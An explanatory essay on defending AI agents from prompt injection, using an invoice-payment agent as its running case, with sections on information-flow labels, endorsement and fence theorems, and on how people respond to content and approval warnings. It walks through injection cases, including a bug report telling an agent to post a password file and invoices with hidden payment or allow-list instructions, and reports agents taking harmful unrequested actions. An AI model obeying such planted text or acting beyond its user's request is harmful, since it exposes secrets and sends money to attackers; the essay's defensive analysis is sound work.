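Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced on 20 May that FIDES was available as an experimental feature in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for developers. Developers label their data sources and state which labels each tool accepts. By default, the software hides untrusted results behind variables and sends questions about them to a quarantined model.

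The announcement describes an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An attacker files a report that tells the agent to read a file of passwords and post the contents as a public comment. With hiding switched off, the agent's model reads this instruction and may follow it. The agent can read the file, but the file's private label then applies to the whole context. The comment tool accepts only public data, so the software blocks the comment. If the attacker asks the agent to change a file instead, the software blocks the change because the file-writing tool doesn't accept untrusted input.

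A developer can have the software ask a person to approve a blocked call. By approving it, that person may endorse or declassify the data without realizing it. The request shows the tool and the label that caused the block but, as Microsoft acknowledges, not the full reasoning behind the labels. Frequent requests would also lead to dialog fatigue.

More worryingly, the framework treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If a developer connects a new mailbox and forgets to label it, the framework treats every email in it as trusted. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled data should count as untrusted instead. That would be safer, but forgotten labels would then cause tasks to fail.

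### Acting on a "safe" verdict

If an agent opens an invoice with all its tools available because the assessor returned level 1, it has endorsed the invoice, meaning that it now lets text that arrived as untrusted influence payments and messages. The invoice's origin has not changed, and the only new evidence is a verdict based on the attacker's own text.

The verdict is untrusted too, so using it to choose an action is also an endorsement, but a much smaller one. An invoice verdict has forty possible values, so it carries at most 5.3 bits, and the company can check what would happen if an attacker chose each one. It can't do that for the invoice itself, because the text could contain any instruction.

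An agent can read an invoice without endorsing it. Its context becomes untrusted, and the policy then blocks consequential actions. Letting the agent keep the tools for those actions after it reads the invoice would be an endorsement. This is why the earlier rule lets a verdict remove permissions but never add them.

A clerk who phones the supplier on a number from the company's records has better grounds for endorsing the bank details, because the attacker doesn't control that conversation.

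### Who must be able to read what

Cecchetti and colleagues study two conditions that make exceptions safer. One is *robust declassification*, developed by earlier researchers, which prevents attackers from influencing what a system reveals. More precisely, if one attack doesn't reveal a secret to an attacker, no other attack will. Anyone the secret's owner doesn't trust must be unable to affect the data being released or the decision to release it.

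*Transparent endorsement*, which the paper introduces, lets a system endorse data only if the data's label permits everyone who may have influenced the data to read it. They must also be permitted to read any secrets that influenced the decision to endorse.

A sealed-bid auction shows why authors need to be able to read what they write. Alice and Bob send bids to a trusted auctioneer. Alice labels her bid so that nobody can see it unless both bidders agree. Bob can't read it, but he can submit "Alice's bid plus one". The auctioneer endorses both bids and then reveals them, and Bob wins by the smallest possible margin. Transparent endorsement forbids the auctioneer from endorsing Bob's bid, because Bob couldn't read the value he submitted. Labelling each bid as readable only by its own bidder prevents Bob from basing his bid on Alice's.

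The earlier attack that made a verdict depend on the company's bank balance works the same way. The attacker has influenced a verdict that they aren't allowed to read, so transparent endorsement forbids the controller from treating it as trusted. An assessor that has read only the invoice doesn't have this problem, because senders are allowed to know anything that follows from their own invoices. This is a formal reason to keep secrets from the assessor. Strictly applied, transparent endorsement also covers detection rules that the company keeps secret, so the company should assume that attackers may learn them.

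The two conditions together form *nonmalleable information flow*. Cecchetti and colleagues designed a small programming language that enforces them, and proved that data that is both secret and untrusted must stay that way. A company could apply these rules to its controller's code. They restrict what the controller can do with a language model's judgement, but don't make that judgement more reliable.

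### Endorsements that cause more endorsements

Garby and colleagues created LLMbda, a small programming language for describing agents. Every value has a label, every step of a program carries the labels forward, and a program can make data more trusted only through an explicit *endorse* command. They proved a form of noninterference for all programs without endorsements, including programs that run code written by a language model, and checked the proof with the software Lean. The theorem allows for the randomness of models, but not for what an observer could learn from a program that never finishes. They also proved that endorsing data can't make a secret public.

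An endorse command has no effect if untrusted data determined whether it would run. So if an attacker's text becomes part of a program, any endorse commands in it do nothing. But if the program has already endorsed that text by mistake, the resulting code runs as trusted and its endorse commands work. One mistaken endorsement then lets the attacker make more, which Garby and colleagues call a cascade.

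The invoice agent could fail in a similar way. Suppose it treats level 1 invoices as trusted and can edit the list of approved suppliers. An attacker hides an instruction in one such invoice to add the attacker's domain to the list. If the agent complies and the company trusts mail from approved suppliers, the attacker no longer needs to fool the assessor with later invoices.

To prevent cascades, Garby and colleagues add an *endorsed bit* to the label. Endorsing a value sets this bit, which spreads to everything computed from the value. Model-written code can use only a version of the endorse command that refuses any value that already has the bit. The team hasn't yet found a full formal definition of the property this achieves. The invoice agent's controller could mark anything it accepted because of a verdict and never let marked data increase the trust in something else.

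Another version of the command endorses only values from a fixed list and leaves any other value untrusted. If the list has *n* values, each endorsement should let through at most log₂(*n*) bits of an attacker's choice, though the team hasn't proved this. The command endorses a copy of the value and then compares the copy with the list. If it compared the untrusted original first, the result would be untrusted too, and the endorsement would do nothing. This is a good model for handling the forty verdicts, but it doesn't work for bank account numbers, which are too varied to list.

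The team also built an agent called Randori in LLMbda and tested it on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with nine attacks on each. They ran every combination three times with each of three models. Randori resisted the attack in all but two of the 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a fraudulent request. The agent endorsed the details because the user had told it to rely on that file. Without endorsement, it would have refused to act on the file, whether the request in it was fraudulent or honest.

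The result is weaker evidence about labels than it appears from the total, because in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack required a tool call that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. Writing the plan before reading anything untrusted was usually enough to stop those attacks. Endorsement helped the agent complete tasks, though the sample was small. With Qwen3.7-plus and no attacks, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs with endorsement and 30 without it.

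### Relative security and the fence theorem

Robust declassification would reject some agents that do what their users want. If Alice tells her agent to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, the agent would be rejected because outsiders influence what it reveals. A company could write a policy for each such exception, but Dongol avoids the need for these policies by comparing the real agent with the reference agent described earlier, which never obeys outside text.

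The comparison is called *relative security*. An attacker can tell two sets of user secrets apart if sending the same content to the real agent gives them different results depending on which set the user has. The real agent is relatively secure if, whenever the attacker can do this, they could also have told the same two sets apart by sending something to the reference agent. The content sent to the two agents can differ, so relative security allows an injection to reveal what a genuine meeting request to the reference agent could also have revealed.

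This test measures what an injection adds, not how much the agent reveals overall. An agent that can do nothing passes, and so does one whose plan already publishes the user's secrets. Removing a tool can make an agent fail. For example, the plan may already send a secret to the attacker, so an injection that sends the same secret through another tool adds nothing. If the company then removes only the tool that the plan uses, the injected message becomes a new leak.

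Dongol's *fence theorem* gives a general way to pass. A fence withdraws every tool that an injection could call when the agent first reads untrusted content, and never gives those tools back. Suppose an agent looks up Alice's account number and then summarises an email for her. The email tells it to load a web address that contains the number. If reading the email withdraws the web tool, the software silently refuses the request and the attacker learns nothing. The theorem shows that a fence makes every plan relatively secure, under these assumptions:

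- A trusted planner writes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, and ordinary software carries it out. This excludes agents whose model chooses every tool call as it goes.
- Each injection causes a single tool call, to a tool that the fence withdraws.
- The model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance. The timing can't depend on a secret or on whether the software refused an earlier call.
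- Every tool call and every untrusted read goes through the software that enforces the fence, and attackers can't see its refusals.
- Attackers see the content and order of the messages they receive, but not their timing. A difference only in the number of messages doesn't count as a leak.
- The run eventually ends. For an agent that runs indefinitely, the theorem needs a model that doesn't keep obeying injections for ever.

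The fence has to take effect before the agent first reads untrusted input. If the agent reads an email, looks up a secret and only then gives up its sending tool, an injection in the email can send the secret before the tool is gone. Giving up the tool between reading the email and looking up the secret still exposes any private data already in memory. The invoice agent has no fence at levels 1 and 2. At level 3, it gives up its tools before opening the invoice, which is early enough.

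A fence would also stop an agent from answering an email after reading it. An agent that handles many emails can get its tools back safely only by starting a fresh session, with nothing from the earlier emails in the model's context. Otherwise, an instruction in an earlier email can make the agent use those tools.

Dongol also sets a requirement for a *sanitiser*, a program that cleans untrusted content before the model reads it. Under this *clean-context condition*, the model must treat nothing in the cleaned content as an instruction, whatever the original content was. If the condition holds, the real agent behaves exactly like the reference agent and is relatively secure under every plan, without a fence.

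The condition depends on the model as well as the sanitiser, since no sanitiser could protect a model that obeyed every text it read. An interface that passes on only values from a fixed schema can meet the condition. The invoice verdict is a good candidate, because the company writes all forty possible values and can test how the agent responds to each. A detector that lets through any invoice it classifies as safe doesn't meet the condition, even if it misses only one attack in 1,000, because the model reads the missed attack unchanged.

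Since relative security covers only leaks, the payment tool needs its own protection.

### Labels and verdicts for the same invoice

The company can use both methods, with labels limiting what any invoice can do and verdicts deciding how to handle each one. The labels might look like this:

| Data | Trust | Who may read it | What it may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account in the supplier records | Trusted | Accounts staff and their agent | Where the money goes |
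| Sender's domain, after a DMARC pass | Trusted | Anyone | Which supplier record to check |
| Text of the email and PDF | Untrusted | The company and the sender | Nothing directly |
| Invoice total, as a number from 0 to 50,000 | Untrusted | The company and the sender | The amount, up to $500 without review |
| Verdict | Untrusted | The company and the sender | Which of the four actions to take |

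The last two rows contain limited endorsements. The sender may read the verdict because it reveals none of the company's secrets, but the company doesn't have to send it. The DMARC result makes only the domain trusted, and the text of the email remains untrusted.

The agent can pay a routine invoice without opening anything. It asks a quarantined model for the total, receives it as a variable, and calls the payment tool with that variable and the account from the supplier records. Trusted data determines which tool the agent calls and where the money goes. The controller checks that the amount is no more than $500 and sends larger payments to a clerk.

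Unusual invoices may need a closer look, and for these the labels require a change to the original design. Before opening any invoice, even at level 1, the agent should give up its forwarding and payment tools, as it already does at level 3. It gets them back when it starts the next invoice in a fresh session. If the agent finds a mistake in an honest invoice, it then can't email the supplier and has to leave a draft for a clerk. The company could allow replies that contain only a standard sentence, but the choice of whether to send one could still reveal one bit of information.

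Suppose the hostile invoice from the hijacked mailbox is wrongly rated level 1. The agent opens it and reads the hidden instruction to approve a payment to the new account. The agent can no longer use the payment tool, which would have paid the account in the supplier records anyway. If the instruction is instead to send the supplier list outside the company, the confidentiality policy blocks that. The attacker can still make the agent write a misleading note to the clerk, so the controller should mark the note as untrusted and show the two account numbers beside it.

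If the assessor correctly returns level 4, the invoice goes unread to the security team, so neither the agent nor the clerk is exposed to the attacker's story. Labels alone would have let it reach the clerk like any other large invoice. The verdict can also determine which waiting invoices the clerk checks first, but it shouldn't exempt a large payment from review, since that would be an endorsement.

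## Warning a person before they look

Even with labels and verdicts, people have to handle the difficult invoices. A clerk reviews the large payments, and the security team opens whatever the agent passed on without reading. A photograph can distress them, a forged approval can deceive them, and a careless click can run a macro. Hidden text won't hijack them, and they usually can't see it.

Distressing content can harm a person as soon as they see it, so the warning has to come first. Fraud and malicious macros do harm only after the person acts, so a warning about fraud can still work beside the payment button, and one about macros can often wait until the person is about to click "Enable Content".

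The controller can stop an agent from opening a level 4 invoice, but a person who gets a warning can usually open the invoice anyway. The warning may also make them anxious or curious. A company therefore has to consider both how often its warnings are right and how they affect the people who read them.

### Revealing content by degrees

The controller can reveal an image in stages. The clerk first sees a category such as "distressing content", then a blurred or grey version, and gets the original only on request. They can stop at any stage if they know enough. This helps because a person can learn roughly what a photograph contains from a blurred version, without the full shock. Partial exposure offers an agent little protection, since a few words of hostile text may be enough to hijack it.

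Content moderators look at images all day to decide what a platform should remove, so they have the most to gain from a warning before they look. *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020) tested six ways of displaying such images. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, each sorted nine images: three sexual, three violent and three safe.

One group saw the originals, and two saw a medium or strong blur that they couldn't change. The other three started with the strong blur and could reduce it with a slider, by clicking to reveal small areas permanently, or by hovering over an area to reveal it temporarily. Afterwards, the workers rated statements about how the job would make them feel.

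| Display | Accuracy compared with no blur | "I would feel emotionally drained" | "I would feel burned out" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blur | – | 40% | 40% |
| Fixed medium blur | 11.5 points lower | 30% | 32% |
| Fixed strong blur | 26.9 points lower | 19% | 16% |
| Slider | 4.5 points lower | 36% | 36% |
| Click to reveal | 1.6 points lower | 51% | 46% |
| Hover to reveal | 0.4 points higher | 18% | 21% |

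The strong fixed blur left people less exhausted but much worse at the task. The three adjustable displays did not significantly change accuracy compared with the originals, and no display significantly changed how long the work took. Das and colleagues recommend the hover version, which significantly reduced overall exhaustion. They suspect the clicking version was tiring because it took so many clicks.

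The evidence on wellbeing is weaker than the evidence on accuracy. The displays made no significant difference to the workers' comfort or to their balance of good and bad feelings, though the slider increased positive emotions. Judging by the percentages, probably only 30 to 40 people used each display, and with this many comparisons a few significant results could be due to chance. The workers had also seen just nine images and were only imagining the job.

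Professional moderators may react differently. Das and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Karunakaran and Ramakrishan that used Google's moderators and review queues. Showing images in grey improved the moderators' mood, and they still flagged the most violent ones effectively, but blurring irritated them. *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023) adds that blurring often hides details a moderator needs. *HateBuffer* (2025) extends the approach to text by modifying hate speech before moderators read it.

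Unlike a moderator, an accounts clerk rarely needs to look at a photograph to do the work. The controller can show the clerk an invoice's supplier, total and due date, and keep any picture covered unless the clerk asks for it.

### Detection on the phone

Millions of people already have an assessor of this kind on their Apple devices. An optional setting called Sensitive Content Warning uses an on-device machine-learning model to check photos and videos received through Messages, AirDrop and several other services. If one might contain nudity, the device blurs it and displays a warning. Since iOS 27, it has done the same for gore and violence. The recipient can then view the photo or video, block the sender or look for help.

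Apple says that because the analysis happens on the device, it receives neither the picture nor any sign that the device detected something. Keeping the detection private matters because, as with the finance director's hospital email, a verdict can reveal private information even if the content stays hidden. However, if a person who receives a nude image in iMessage reports the sender, the device sends the image to Apple, which may forward the report to the police. Google describes a similar feature in its Messages app and says that the feature doesn't send Google identifiable data, the images it classifies or the results.

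A model on the phone avoids the leaks that come with looking up hashes on somebody else's server. But an attacker can buy the same phone and adjust an image until the phone no longer blurs it.

Apple has a stricter version for children, called Communication Safety, which is on by default on most of its devices. Before showing a child a blurred picture, the phone offers alternatives, such as messaging a trusted adult, and asks the child to confirm the choice. If a parent has set a passcode, a child under 13 also needs the parent to enter it. Since iOS 27, the parent can uncover parts of the picture with a slider and decide without seeing all of it.

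### Curiosity and content warnings

Blurring only protects people who leave the blur in place. Similarly, a *trigger warning*, a notice that the material ahead may be distressing, only protects people who use it to avoid the material or prepare for it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) combined the results of 12 studies and found little sign that warnings helped people do either.

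The mental-health website Life in Mind gives the preprint's effect sizes in a summary with the same title. Each is a value of *d*, the difference between the averages for warned and unwarned people divided by the standard deviation. Warnings increased anxiety before viewing by 0.43 (confidence interval 0.09 to 0.77). If anxiety follows a bell curve, the average warned person was more anxious than about two-thirds of unwarned people. The effect on distress after viewing was 0.02 (−0.05 to 0.10), so warnings in these studies reduced distress very little, if at all. The effect on avoidance was 0.06 (−0.09 to 0.21).

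The strength of these studies is that they compare warned with unwarned people, which can show what a warning causes. The Association for Psychological Science's *Caution* cites nine studies for the distress result and five for the avoidance result, so the distress result is the firmest. All of the studies measured people on a single occasion, so they can't show whether small effects build up over months of warnings.

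Warnings deter people less than people expect. *A nervous wait* (2023) showed 263 people a simulated Instagram feed for five minutes, with the unpleasant pictures blurred behind a warning. On average they uncovered 70.7% of the blurred pictures they came across, and about half the participants uncovered every one. The researchers had already excluded 34 people who said they uncovered pictures because they thought the task required it. In *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, 48% of students thought a warning would lead them to avoid the material, and 71% thought it would lead others to.

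The participants became more anxious during the five minutes, but that experiment couldn't separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the pictures. In a second experiment, some people saw the warning screens with no way to uncover them, and others saw plain grey rectangles. The people who saw the warnings became more anxious even though there was nothing to see behind them. A false alarm can therefore make a human reader anxious even if they obey it.

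Experiments with simulated feeds may exaggerate curiosity, because participants know that a university has chosen the pictures. Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025) describes a diary study that avoided this problem. For a week, 261 people aged 17 to 25 recorded the warnings they saw in ordinary life. Nearly 90% of those who saw a warning looked anyway, mostly out of curiosity. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether they would have looked without a warning. It also relied on participants to notice warnings and record them honestly.

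The people who most need warnings do not seem to act on them more than others do. In the diary study, people with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, anxiety or depression were no more likely to avoid the content. *To look or not to look* (Simister, Bridgland and Takarangi, 2024) likewise found that people with such vulnerabilities uncovered screened pictures about as often as anyone else.

More informative wording may help. Simister (2024), in *Beyond the blur*, found that people uncovered pictures least often when the screen described what was behind it. With a description, people don't have to look to find out what the picture shows. The description should be brief, because in *Adding brief content-related information to sensitive-content screens* (2024), detailed descriptions made people more anxious than a standard warning did, but short ones did not. Simister also found that instructions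 on how to cope, such as by thinking about something else, reduced distress after viewing.

Heterodox Academy's *The Illusion of 'Following the Science' in the War Over Trigger Warnings*, by the researchers behind the meta-analysis, is more doubtful about the effect of wording. It reports that earlier studies tried many versions of warnings, both vague and specific, and found little difference between them. This may conflict less with Simister's result than it seems to, because most of the evidence in the meta-analysis concerned how people felt, while Simister's result concerns whether they looked. A description could lead fewer people to look without making the picture less upsetting to those who do.

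### Warnings that people heed

Browser warnings have a much better record. *Alice in Warningland*, by Akhawe and Felt, used data that Firefox and Chrome collected automatically on more than 25 million security warnings. People continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, a quarter of Chrome's, and a third of Firefox's warnings about SSL, the technology that encrypts a connection and checks the site's identity.

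The data records real decisions by people who didn't know anyone was studying them. But it lacks a comparison group that saw no warning, and it doesn't show how often continuing past a warning was a mistake. Someone who ignores an SSL warning on their own company's badly configured site may be right to do so.

The contrast with content warnings probably comes partly from what a person gets by continuing. Uncovering a blurred picture shows them something unusual, whereas continuing to a malware site risks damaging their computer, and they may find what they wanted elsewhere. The browser also stops the page from loading until they deliberately choose to continue.

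A warning's design also makes a large difference. When Chrome adopted an SSL warning that used visual cues to promote the safe choice, the share of people who heeded the warning rose from 37% to 62%. A field experiment before the release had found an increase of nearly 30 percentage points, so the new design very likely caused the rise.

Familiarity with a site also matters. *Your Reputation Precedes You*, by Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, examined how people's browsing history and a site's reputation affect their response to Chrome's malware warning. In the case of the hijacked mailbox, the warning concerns a supplier the clerk has paid without trouble for years. A risk level alone may not outweigh that experience, so the warning has to explain that a genuine supplier's account can send a fraudulent invoice.

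### Approving what an agent does

People who supervise agents see far more warnings than people who browse the web. A coding agent such as Claude Code used to ask for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. These requests cause the dialog fatigue that Willison described, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls *approval fatigue*.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. But other habits suggest that many users are tired of being asked. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and by June 2026 almost half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt.

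Stronger evidence comes from a controlled study in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a classifier instead of the user judges the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands.

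The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than someone with their own code at stake, but people who know they are being evaluated might take extra care. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that its classifier could replace the prompts. Even so, the true catch rate could be much higher than 13.6% and routine approval would still not look like a reliable safeguard.

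A second check adds little if the person doing it has stopped reading. The testers caught only six commands that auto mode missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users choose their own mode, and those who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work.

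Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many rejected plans are probably unsuitable rather than dangerous, but the difference shows that people still use their judgement when questions are infrequent and about something they care about.

A risk label on each request might make a dangerous command stand out. Anthropic's experiment changed only the text of the request, so it didn't test whether a label would help. That probably depends on how often the label appears and how often it is right. The detector in the earlier mailbox example raises about ten false alarms for every real one, and a clerk who has checked ten flagged invoices and found them honest will be tempted to approve the eleventh without checking it. A reassuring label, such as "level 1" on a fraudulent invoice, gives the clerk a reason not to read it.

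The company could therefore show clerks no label at levels 1 and 2, and let ordinary code handle routine payments without asking anyone. Auto mode similarly returns to manual approval only after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, which are few enough for people to give each one their attention.

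The company can also use Anthropic's method to test how well its own clerks catch fraud. It could occasionally put a harmless imitation of a fraudulent invoice in the review queue, with the payment disabled, and count how many clerks approve it. If clerks catch fewer of these invoices as the day goes on, shorter review sessions may help more than a brighter label.

### What the label should say

OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" label marks a product feature rather than an input. According to OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*, it means the feature introduces risks that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address, most often prompt injection. The Codex settings screen for internet access also explains what will change, what risks may follow and when access is appropriate. OpenAI may remove the label once it considers the risks reasonably mitigated.

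Developers see this label in the settings rather than at every command, which should limit warning fatigue. But if a company put the same label on its invoice inbox, it would appear above every invoice, and the clerk couldn't use it to tell honest invoices from fraudulent ones.

A label for a particular invoice should name the danger briefly, state what not to do and offer a safe alternative. "Level 4" does none of these. As with the reason codes suggested earlier, the company can write the sentences in advance:

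| Category | Warning to the clerk | What the clerk can open first |
|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | "The bank account on this invoice is not the one in our records. Do not pay it. Phone the supplier on the number we hold." | The invoice, with both account numbers beside it |
| Malicious code | "This spreadsheet contains a program that may be harmful. Do not open it in Excel." | A picture of the visible sheet |
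| Distressing content | "This email includes a photograph of an injury." | The text, with the photograph covered |
| Instructions aimed at an agent | "This PDF contains hidden text written for AI systems. Do not copy it into the assistant." | The PDF, in an isolated viewer |

The third warning needs more detail than the current schema provides, because "distressing content" could also mean a threat or a sexual image. Splitting that category into three would increase the number of possible verdicts from 40 to 50, but this small increase is worthwhile because a more specific description may satisfy the clerk's curiosity.

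The warning about bank details should appear again when the clerk is about to pay. By then they have read the email, and a competent fraudster will have explained the new account in it, perhaps by mentioning a recent change of bank. The warning could apply the lesson of Chrome's redesign by making the phone call the prominent option and requiring a deliberate step to continue. If the clerk clicks through anyway, the payment tool will still only pay accounts in the supplier records.

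The most useful warning also depends on the reader. When an agent will read the invoice from the hijacked mailbox, the verdict mentions the hidden instruction but not the false account number. The same verdict would mislead a clerk, who can't be hijacked by the hidden text and might conclude that the invoice is otherwise safe to pay. The controller should therefore request a new verdict when the invoice passes from the agent to the clerk.
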